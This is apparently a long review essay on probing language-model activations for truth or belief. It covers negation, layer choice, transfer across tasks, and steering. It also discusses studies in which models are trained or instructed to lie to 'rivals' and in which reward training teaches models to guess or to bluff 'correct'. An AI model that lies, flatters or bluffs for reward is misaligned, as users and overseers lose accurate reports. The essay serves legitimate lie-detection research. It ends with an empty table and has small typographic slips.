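Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for truth without using labels. They paired each question with a "yes" and a "no" and searched for a direction in the model's activations that separated the two. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on labelled statements that also worked on subjects outside its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out that this kind of probe failed on negated sentences.

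Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that a straight line is enough to separate true statements from false ones, and that a line found on one set of statements works on others. They also tried a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which uses the direction from the average activation of the false statements to the average of the true ones. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the mass-mean probe did worse than a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B but about as well on the larger Llama-2 models.

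Garg's check supports the claim about transfer. Probes trained on the number comparisons were up to 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations. A classifier given only the wording was 49% accurate, because the phrasing of a number comparison doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary.

### Negation and the choice of layer

Bao and colleagues suspected that the failure on negation came from the models rather than the probes. For each of six topics, they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four each with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Bao and colleagues concluded that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even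 if the probe barely beat guessing.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, the probes were almost perfect on other plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both. One plausible explanation is that the early layers encode whether a city and a country belong together, and the model processes the "not" only later.

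Bao and colleagues probed a single layer in each model, layer 12 or 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, the direction that negation reverses was still about as strong as the one that holds for both affirmative and negated statements. Some of the failures that Bao and colleagues attributed to weaker models may therefore have come from probing too early a layer.

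### From statements to a model's own answers

Probes trained on plain statements can also classify answers to questions as true or false. Bao and colleagues' probes beat chance on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers to trivia questions. Putting wrong answers among the worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes seemed to respond to the final answer and not to how truthful the whole text was.

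As a practical test, the researchers used a probe to filter the model's trivia answers, 55.3% of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1` of those were right, which implies that it accepted 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. The probe's ability to tell true from false partly carried over from statements to answers, but not enough to remove most of the errors.

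Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, published the same month. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven sets of questions and, in their main tests, Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes trained on one of the three general-knowledge sets also worked on the other two, but those trained on biology or mathematics generally did not transfer. A probe trained on six sets at once still did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh directly.

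Azizian and colleagues explained this by the angles between the probes. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, which they call near-orthogonal, while two of the general-knowledge sets scored above 0.7. But "near-orthogonal" is a loose description, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's, would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so many of these probes may have had a good deal in common.

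The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Bao and colleagues started from statements written by someone other than the model and labelled true or false. Azizian and colleagues labelled whether the model had answered correctly, which a probe could predict from signs that a question is easy. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, also worked with models' own errors and found that probes transferred between tasks that need similar skills, but not to all tasks. On trivia, where the Bao and Azizian studies overlap most, both found some transfer. MMLU includes mathematics and biology, but Bao and colleagues combined its 57 subjects into one score, which could hide failures in some of them.

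### Shared and separate directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model can have both shared and specialised truth directions. They worked mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A true statement about fiction, for instance, is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

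The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions twice, the second time adding an invented biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model switched from its first answer to the user's. The label therefore depended on the model's apparent belief, not the facts, so this test is the most relevant one for measuring indifference. The probes also failed when the model had to play a dishonest person and true statements counted as lies, which raises the question of whether the probes detect truth or the expected answer.

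Yet a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one kind. So a shared direction existed, although training on one kind of truth did not find it. Ying and colleagues suggest that an ordinary probe picks up a mixture of shared and specialised features, and fails on other kinds of truth when the specialised features dominate.

To separate directions shared across kinds of truth from those specific to one kind, the researchers trained a probe on all the kinds together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. The first direction was 85% accurate on logic and 100% accurate on a test about insider trading, and the next few also worked across all the kinds. After removing these shared directions, the researchers still found others that were accurate for one kind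 of truth and close to guessing for the rest.

Ying and colleagues also show why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead. It gives equal weight to every dimension, but their activations varied along fewer than 100 directions in a space of 8,192. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions where the activations hardly vary, and still classify nearly every statement alike. They therefore compared probes a and b with

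cos(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb),

where Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations, records how much they vary in each direction and together. This version accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In the data of Azizian and colleagues, the ordinary cosine accounted for only 35%.

The angles in the earlier study are thus weak evidence that models have unrelated truth directions. The failures to transfer are still good evidence, because Azizian and colleagues measured them directly. When they trained one probe on all seven sets of questions, it performed only slightly worse than the specialized probes, much as Ying and colleagues would predict. Under either explanation, a researcher can't assume that a probe works on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on, and a model under pressure to please may well produce such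 statements.

### Harder tasks, instructions and unfamiliar text

Poulis and colleagues used tasks that become harder step by step. The factual tasks start with the location of one city and progress to claims like "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany." The arithmetic tasks go from one operation to three. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

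These declines could have two causes. In the five-city task, the activations did contain information about which claims were true, but along a different direction. In the hardest arithmetic task, they may have contained little such information. A model with 8 billion parameters has to judge whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) equals 13 without writing down any steps, and it may not have worked out the answer by the time it reaches the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer the questions, so we can't tell from their data whether the models lacked a truth direction or didn't know the answers. Longer statements were also harder, and length itself may have contributed to the declines.

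Adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question were almost at right angles by the ordinary cosine. The question also improved some kinds of transfer. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts when the model just read the statements, but its average AUROC was 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgment. Four ways of asking gave closely aligned probes or similar results, so the presence of a question seems to matter more than its exact wording. A probe trained while a model reads facts may therefore be a poor guide to what the model encodes while it answers a customer.

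All of these tests move a finished probe to new material. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, instead trained a new probe each time they altered the statements. If even the new probe fails, the problem is not just that the direction has moved. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, negated the statements, put the words in the order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, and translated the text into French and Spanish. To measure how unlike ordinary training text the results were, they used perplexity,

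PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token)),

where the sum runs over the N tokens and P is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Improbable text has a high perplexity.

On simple statements in their original form, probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96. The scores fell as perplexity rose, and the same happened on other datasets and in most of the ten models. Negation did not lower the scores. This fits the other studies, since negated sentences' activations contain information about truth, but a probe trained on plain sentences may not find it. Translation lowered the scores sharply even though perplexity hardly rose, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't fully explain the drops. Some of the typing errors may also have made names unrecognisable, and a model that can't tell which city a sentence is about can't encode whether the sentence is true.

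The evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Haller and colleagues found that scores fell most steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, and hardly at all for Gemma-3 4B. Bao and colleagues found that the largest models were the most consistent. These results could both be right, because one study applied existing probes to negated sentences and the other retrained probes on damaged text. A probe on the 70B model also has twice as many weights to fit as one on the 8B model, which may make it easier to disrupt. Running both tests on the same models would show whether larger models encode truth more robustly.

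### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A probe with two labels has to place every statement between "true" and "false", even when the model encodes no belief about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, consider this one of three mistaken assumptions in earlier work. Another is that labels based on human knowledge match what the model has learned. We can look up whether Bissau is in Congo, but a model whose training data never included the name may encode nothing about it. The third is that the final token carries the signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be true or false until the word "Latvia", and the model might not carry the information on to the full stop.

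The dataset for the sAwMIL probe contains true and false statements about city locations, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, along with statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The invented ones stand in for statements the model can't have learned anything about. sAwMIL combines three classifiers, one each for separating true, false and "neither" statements from the rest. It examines every token and learns which are informative, but looks for the signal only in the words that complete the claim. A calibration step lets it give more than one label when it is uncertain.

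Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared probes on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Probes trained only on true and false statements did moderately well on the correlation test, which used new statements from the subject a probe was trained on, and worse on the generalisation test, which used the other subjects. They often labelled the invented statements "true" or "false" with confidence, even though the researchers had let them return "neither" when unsure. The comparison was not quite even, because only the three-way probes were trained on "neither" statements. But sAwMIL also generalised better than a simpler three-way probe that read the last token. When asked directly, many models favoured one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, said "false" too often, which reflects its response criterion.

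The manipulation test measured whether the directions affect what a model writes. The researchers cut off a statement just before its last part, such as "Latvia", and pushed the activations along the direction, first one way and then the other. They recorded how this changed the log probability of the correct ending and of a random ending of the same length. They counted only the change in the correct ending beyond the change in the random one, because a push that shifts every word equally has nothing to do with truth. The effect, divided by the unexplained variation, was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a mass-mean probe.

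An older method that allows for negation reached 0.411, although it had done poorly on the first two tests. A direction can therefore influence a model's output without reliably indicating what is true. The measure also ignores the sign of the effect, so the figures alone don't show that a push towards "true" made the correct ending more likely. In a similar experiment on a smaller Llama, Ying and colleagues found small effects with different signs. Most of the specialised directions widened the gap between the correct and an incorrect answer, by 0.05 on average, while the shared direction narrowed it by 0.07.

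Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, and inferred that models do not encode the two on a single line. The design partly explains this result, because a direction that separates true statements from both other groups has to point away from both. If the three groups formed the corners of an equilateral triangle, the "true" and "false" directions would have a cosine of −0.5, not −1, regardless of how the model handled truth.

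The third label is still the most useful part of the work for measuring indifference. MASK sets aside propositions on which a model has no stable belief, and Şenol and colleagues could not tell whether a model that described an invented institute believed the institute was real. A reliable three-way probe could fill both gaps. The table shows how a researcher might interpret a model's assertion under the definitions used here.

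| What the activations encode | Interpretation if the model asserts the statement |
|---|---|
| True | Honest, and an honest error if the statement is false |
| False | Contradicts the model's belief, so possibly a lie |
| Neither | A claim made without a belief |

The probe has to pass a harder test before anyone relies on the bottom row. Words such as "Staakess" look strange, so a classifier could recognise them as strange without detecting the absence of a belief. A model can also lack beliefs about things described in familiar words, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest more natural examples, such as events after a model's training data ended.

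### Why a probe's score can rise with accuracy

A probe's AUROC is scored against the facts, so it depends on how accurate the model's beliefs are. Suppose a model has the right belief about 80% of the true statements in a test set and 80% of the false ones. A probe that read those beliefs perfectly and labeled each statement "true" or "false" would have an AUROC of 0.80. The shortfall would come from the model's mistakes, though a researcher might attribute it to the probe. If further training raised both percentages to 95%, the AUROC would rise to 0.95, even if the model's claims followed its beliefs no more closely than before.

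Speaker A, who always says what A believes, and speaker C, who says "true" to everything, would also get the same score if they had the same beliefs. A high AUROC can show that there is something the claims could depend on, but not that they depend on it. Haller and colleagues saw the effect of knowledge on MMLU, where AUROC was higher for questions the model answered correctly than for the full set.

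Probes that predict whether a model's own answer is right are even harder to interpret. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, and the model need not encode that relation. Its hidden-state probe predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than simple features of the prompt, such as the kind of question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations raised AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06 over signals available in the output. Much of what these probes detect may be question difficulty.

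Researchers comparing a model before and after training can fit a probe at each stage using only facts that the model answered correctly and consistently both before and after. This prevents newly learned facts from improving the second probe's score.

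## What a truth probe measures and whether the model uses it

Researchers usually train truth probes on simple facts that the model knows. For each statement, the truth, the model's belief and the answer it is about to give all have the same label. A probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones could have learned any of the three, and adding more statements of the same kind won't show which.

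The table gives four situations in which a model responds to the statement "The museum opens at ten". Each of the three columns of readings shows what a probe would output if it had learned the property in that column's heading, such as "Fact".

| Situation | Fact | Belief | Coming answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | True | True | True |
| Honest mistake | False | True | True |
| Claim against a correct belief | True | True | False |
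| Claim against a mistaken belief | True | False | True |

In an honest mistake, the model's answer matches its belief but not the fact, whereas an answer that contradicts a correct belief matches neither. Any two of the last three rows are enough to tell all three columns apart.

A probe that has learned to predict the model's upcoming answer would distort a measurement of indifference the most. Its reading would match every claim, so even speaker C, who calls everything true, would appear perfectly honest. One way to check for this is to test whether the probe adds information about truth beyond the model's own output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) ran this test on the half of the statements about which each model was most confident. On a standard set of simple statements, a logistic probe ranked true statements above false ones better than the model's stated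 confidence did in all 15 models.

### Separating the fact from the belief

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected eight answers from each of four models to each mathematics and film question, and kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model whether it believed its answer was correct. For example, a model might make an honest mistake by answering that 14 × 14 is 197 and then giving an 86% probability that this is right. The models also judged some of their correct answers to be wrong, and those answers belong in the bottom row of the table.

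After the early layers, the probes usually scored wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, as expected if a probe tracks what the model believes rather than whether the answer is correct. Even a direction fitted only to correct and incorrect answers, without the model's judgements, followed those judgements in all eight tests where it was fitted on one subject and applied to the other.

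This is encouraging for measuring indifference, which requires knowing what the model believes. But the label "truth probe" may be misleading, because a probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers the model judges correct. Lu's evidence comes only from questions on which the model's answers varied and its later judgement was confident, so the finding may not apply to beliefs in general.

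### When the truth and the expected answer have the same label

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the model is supposed to give. The model's instructions state a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each question assigns new letters to the two values, for instance L for 0 and K for 1, so neither letter consistently corresponds to the truth.

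With allies, the true value and the expected answer are always the same. Training a probe on ally conversations to read the truth therefore means giving it exactly the labels it would get if it were learning to read the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the same probe's scores must add up to one:

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

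Ordinary validation misses the problem because it tests the probe on new conversations of the kind used in training. The two labels still agree in those conversations, so a probe can be 100% accurate whichever label it has learned.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations across three training runs. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

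| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, probe trained on allies | AUROC, probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives every rival the same value | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, gives every rival the same value | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

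Several controls rule out simpler explanations. A probe that only detected rivals would score 0.5, because every test conversation involved a rival. In a version of the game without letters, removing the direction that distinguishes the two answer tokens hardly changed the ally-trained probe's readings. In four reward-trained models, the directions of the ally-trained probe and the probe trained on both groups were 54 to 58 degrees apart at the final layer. They would have been 180 degrees apart if one probe were just the other with its sign reversed.

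The probe might still have read a copy of the value from the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu had Gemma-2-9B infer the value from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. A probe could read a stated value by layer 4, but an inferred one only after layer 16, with an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. That delay is good evidence against simple copying. However, the model in this test was told to deceive, and it lied to rivals only about half the time. Three attempts to train a model with rewards to lie about an inferred value failed. The probe trained on both groups also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers.

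The game also exposed a problem with retraining a probe for every condition. Jayabahu tested 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals on an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained separately for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, which would suggest that some wordings reversed the model's representation of truth. But a single probe, trained under another wording and not retrained, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. For one wording, both the retrained probe and the fixed probe were perfect on allies, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

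A fixed probe can also mislead. One trained on stated values fell as low as 0.282 on inferred values, although a retrained probe reached 1.000. Comparisons of a model before and after training should therefore report results from both probes, because a difference in the retrained probe's results alone may come from the probe rather than the model.

An apparent effect of reward training disappeared when the versions being compared lied equally often. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reward training but at least 0.985 when the model was only instructed to deceive. But the instructed model lied to only 73.5% of rivals. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs from other model families in which both versions lied to every rival, and the probe scored 0.000 on all of them.

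### Instructions and documents that change the reading

In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements truthfully, neutrally or deceptively. Llama-3.1-8B judged 97% of simple statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to deceive. Probes could predict whether it would answer "True" or "False" under all three instructions, most accurately around layer 14.

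Long and colleagues suggest that the model preserves the fact and changes only its choice of word in later layers. That may be right, but the probe results can't establish it. A model that fully obeys the deceptive instruction always gives the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts its answers also predicts the truth once the probe's labels are swapped.

Role-play can separate the belief from the answer more cleanly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) first establishes a model's belief from five neutral answers to each question. The model then plays a character who holds the opposite view. But the study leaves out questions that the model first got wrong, so the fact and the belief always match, and a probe could pass by reading either. It might also respond to how likely or coherent a statement sounds, a possibility that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*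 (2026) raises about its own probes.

Conversation can also change the probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and left it unchanged while the user replied. The reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. The user may have changed the model's belief, or the probe may have been measuring the model's answer rather than its belief all along.

Documents in the prompt change the truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) instructed four models to support or reject each statement, with and without a relevant document. For each statement, they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one, then measured the angle between the resulting vectors with and without the document. The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and most closely aligned in the middle layers.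 In later layers, the angle either stabilized or grew again.

Documents that contradicted what a model was expected to know changed the direction most. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant or meaningless text did. Documents also tended to push the activations for true and false statements further apart, though not in every model. Neither change reliably predicted how the probabilities of "True" and "False" would shift.

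Each of these directions comes from comparing an instructed "Yes" with an instructed "No", so some of the rotation may reflect the answer rather than the truth. Even so, researchers who want to probe a shopping assistant should train and test the probe with a product list in the prompt.

### Readable truth that does not affect the claim

Two models in Jayabahu's game gave every rival the same value, even though a probe could read the true value perfectly from their activations. The models encoded the truth but did not use it when answering rivals, which is what truth indifference means at the level of activations. The Llama version still told allies the truth every time, so it was indifferent only when answering rivals.

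When Jayabahu split Llama's answers to rivals by the true value, the model was right every time the value was 1 and wrong every time it was 0. The overall share of false answers, 46.5%, hides this pattern and makes Llama appear to lie to rivals about half the time. Gemma, by contrast, must have used the value in some way, because it gave every rival the opposite value.

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers can steer the model along it and record what happens to the claims:

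h′ = h + αw,

where h is the original list of activations, w is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the size and sign of the push. If the claims depend on this direction, a push towards "true" should make the model call more statements true, and a push the other way should make it call fewer true.

Kenneth Li and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 as inference-time intervention. They shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, to get more truthful answers. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the direction from a mass-mean probe worked much better for this than one from a logistic probe. A direction that is good for detecting truth is therefore not necessarily good for changing what a model says.

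Jayabahu found a larger mismatch in a Gemma-2-9B model told to deceive rivals. When the true value was 1, pushing along the ally-trained direction at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both allies and rivals predicted the truth better, but pushing along it moved the share only between 37% and 52%.

### Comparing the effect with random directions

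Pushing a model's activations far enough in any direction can change its answers. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), pushes along six random directions flipped 35% of answers on average. Reporting a 40% flip rate for a chosen direction without this comparison would greatly exaggerate that direction's effect. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends random directions of equal size as a control, along with paraphrases and matched statements with the opposite label.

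In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared pushes along a probe's direction with pushes along random directions in Qwen2-7B, using 617 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.94. Without a push, the model's error rate was 56%. The strongest push towards "incorrect" raised it to 61%, and the strongest push towards "correct" lowered it to 52%, a total range of 9.1 percentage points. Random directions changed the rate by only 0.8 points, and directions at right angles to the probe's by 0.3. Five other models showed the same pattern, and the six models' total ranges were between 2.8 and 10.0 points.

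The result shows that this direction affects what the models say. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the models are pushed along the direction and at which layer, so the result does not show that beliefs account for only nine points of their answers. Cho and colleagues also labelled the answers by whether they were true, so the direction may not represent the models' beliefs.

Another weakness of testing use by adding the same pattern to every statement is that it should make the model more likely to answer "true" to all of them. This is a change in the response criterion, and a direction that only encoded a preference for the word "true" would have the same effect. Removing the direction gives more information. If the model had been using it to tell true from false, it should then answer "true" to believed and disbelieved statements at more similar rates.

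In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed a truth direction from Gemma-2-9B while it followed the deceptive instruction from Long and colleagues. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model called 710 of 800 statements true and was right about only 40% of them. Its activations therefore distinguished true from false statements far better than its answers did.

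The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, few of which are active at once. They ranked 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature. Only two features made the top 16 in both rankings. They then removed different parts of the activations and counted how many answers changed.

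| What the researchers removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The features most aligned with the probe affected its reading more than the features ranked highly on both lists did, but affected the answers less. A change in a probe's reading is therefore weak evidence that the model's claims will change.

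Removing the features ranked highly on both lists did not make the model more honest. Across the 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These figures imply that at least 70 of the 86 statements were true. The removed features may have supported "True" specifically for true statements, which would mean the model was using the truth. But a general push towards "False" could have had the same effect if the model favoured "True" less strongly on those statements, as it might when instructed to deceive. The study covers only one model and one layer, so it can't show which explanation is more common.

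When removing a direction doesn't change a model's answers, researchers also need to check that they removed the information. Jayabahu removed a truth direction from the reward-trained Gemma and saw no change in its answers, but a new probe could still recover the value perfectly, so the model could still have been using it through other directions.

### What a probe-based index of indifference would need

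The probe would first have to work on cases in which the fact, the model's belief and its answer differ. Those cases should come from the situation the index is meant to measure, with similar prompts, documents and pressures. The researcher could then use the probe's reading as the measure of belief and calculate H − F, which is how often the model calls a statement true when it believes it, minus how often it does so when it disbelieves it.

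The index would also need a measured effect on the claims, compared with random changes of the same size:

effect = fall in H − F after removing the truth direction − average fall after random changes.

Suppose the gap is initially 60 percentage points, then 20 after the researcher removes the truth direction and 57 on average after the random changes. Removing the direction narrows the gap by 40 points, compared with 3 for the random changes. The effect is the 37-point difference, so much of the link between belief and claim depends on that direction. The changes should also stay within the normal range of activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests for this by rescaling a steering change to the size of one that occurs naturally in the model.

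An effect near zero would not by itself show that a model is indifferent. If H − F is large, the model's claims follow its beliefs by some route the researcher hasn't found. If H − F is also near zero, indifference is the better explanation, provided that the probe measures the model's beliefs rather than the facts.

None of the intervention studies described here meets all of these conditions. Cho and colleagues compared their results with random directions but did not separate what is true from what the model believes. Jayabahu separated the truth from the expected answer, but the main game states the value in the prompt, so the model has no false beliefs about it. Models that researchers have trained on invented documents, like the ones that learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F, could supply the missing cases of false belief. A researcher could ask such a model about the temperature,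 both when it has a reason to lie and when it doesn't, and check whether the probe follows the implanted belief, the correct temperature or the model's answer.

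## How reward training separates what a model says from what it represents

Researchers train a model on invented documents to change what it believes, whereas reward training rewards only what the model says. The shopping assistant learned to promise missing features because that pleased its simulated customers. Like RLHF, RLVR can reward a model for claims that its beliefs don't support, even though a grading program can't be flattered.

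### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare right-or-wrong benchmarks to an exam on which students bluff. If a right answer scores one point and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

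A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining pay the same. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the correct figure and point out that offering three-quarters of a point for "I don't know" creates the same incentive.

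Their later paper also shows how right-or-wrong scoring discourages improvements. They had four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers differed. All four gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A developer choosing between versions by accuracy alone would have rejected the change.

This kind of guessing is only partly indifferent to truth. Whether the model makes a claim no longer depends on its confidence, but what it claims still depends on what it encodes, because the best guess is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

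Models make some guesses with almost no belief behind them. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained on error-free text will invent details that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any reward training if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Rewards that never penalise a guess do not remove these inventions. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that such rewards often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers on subjects outside the training.

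### When a bluff pays more than an attempt

Reward training encourages guessing because the grader has no access to the model's confidence. A different problem arises when the grader can check one verdict but not its opposite. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied models that judge whether a Python function is correct. When a model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the function should fail, a program can check the answer by running the function on that input. An answer of "correct" can't be checked this way, because passing a set of tests doesn't prove that a function has no bugs.

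The reward in their experiment pays b for "correct", without any check, and r for "buggy" with an input that works. It pays nothing for "buggy" with an input that doesn't. When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. Looking for a failing input earns r only if the model finds one. If it succeeds with probability p, an attempt earns pr on average, so attempts pay better than bluffs when

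pr/b > 1.

Suppose p is 0.7 and b is 1. If r is 1.2, the average reward for an attempt is 0.84, which is less than the reward for the bluff. If r is 1.6, the average is 1.12, which is more. The two rewards are equal when r is about 1.43.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for RLVR, turns this comparison into a change in behaviour. It samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four of eight answers are bluffs and four are attempts. With r = 1.2, the group's expected average is 0.92, so bluffs score 0.08 above it and attempts 0.08 below. With r = 1.6, the average is 1.06, and bluffs score 0.06 below it.

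Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model received some facts, some rules and a goal, and had to say whether the goal followed from them. It could support "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that did follow. A program could have checked both, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it stood in for "correct". They measured recall, the share of underivable goals that the model reported as underivable, and called it honesty. Strictly, it is the accuracy of the model's claims about underivable goals.

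The threshold was tested against outcomes in seven conditions covering Datalog, code and mathematics. A run counted as collapsed if its final recall was 20% or less, and as surviving if it was 60% or more. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed, while most runs below 1 did, often within 40 training steps.

An overall accuracy figure can hide such a collapse. Before reward training, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters recognised 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones. After training at pr/b = 0.95, it called every program correct, so its verdict no longer depended on the program. Its accuracy would still have risen from 79% to 90% on a test where nine in ten programs were correct, though it would have fallen from 73% to 50% on a test with equal numbers of correct and buggy programs.

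Bottman and Oblomkov also tried a penalty for errors like the one Kalai and colleagues propose. Qwen2.5-1.5B earned 1 point for solving a grade-school mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so abstaining should score higher on average once λ exceeds 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. With λ at 0.6, the trained model abstained on 1 to 3% of new problems. With λ at 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

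That model's "I don't know" had become as uninformative as speaker C's "true". A penalty of 9.4 should discourage only those answers in which the model has less than about 90% confidence, but the training suppressed answers in general. So penalising errors is not enough to make a model abstain only when it is unsure.

### The checker and the lottery

Two rewards with the same average value at the start of training can lead to opposite results. To show this, Bottman and Oblomkov compared their checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of r for "underivable" with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the supporting list was right. Each row of the table gives final recall for every run of a 3-billion-parameter model with a starting p of 0.77.

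| pr/b | Checker | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
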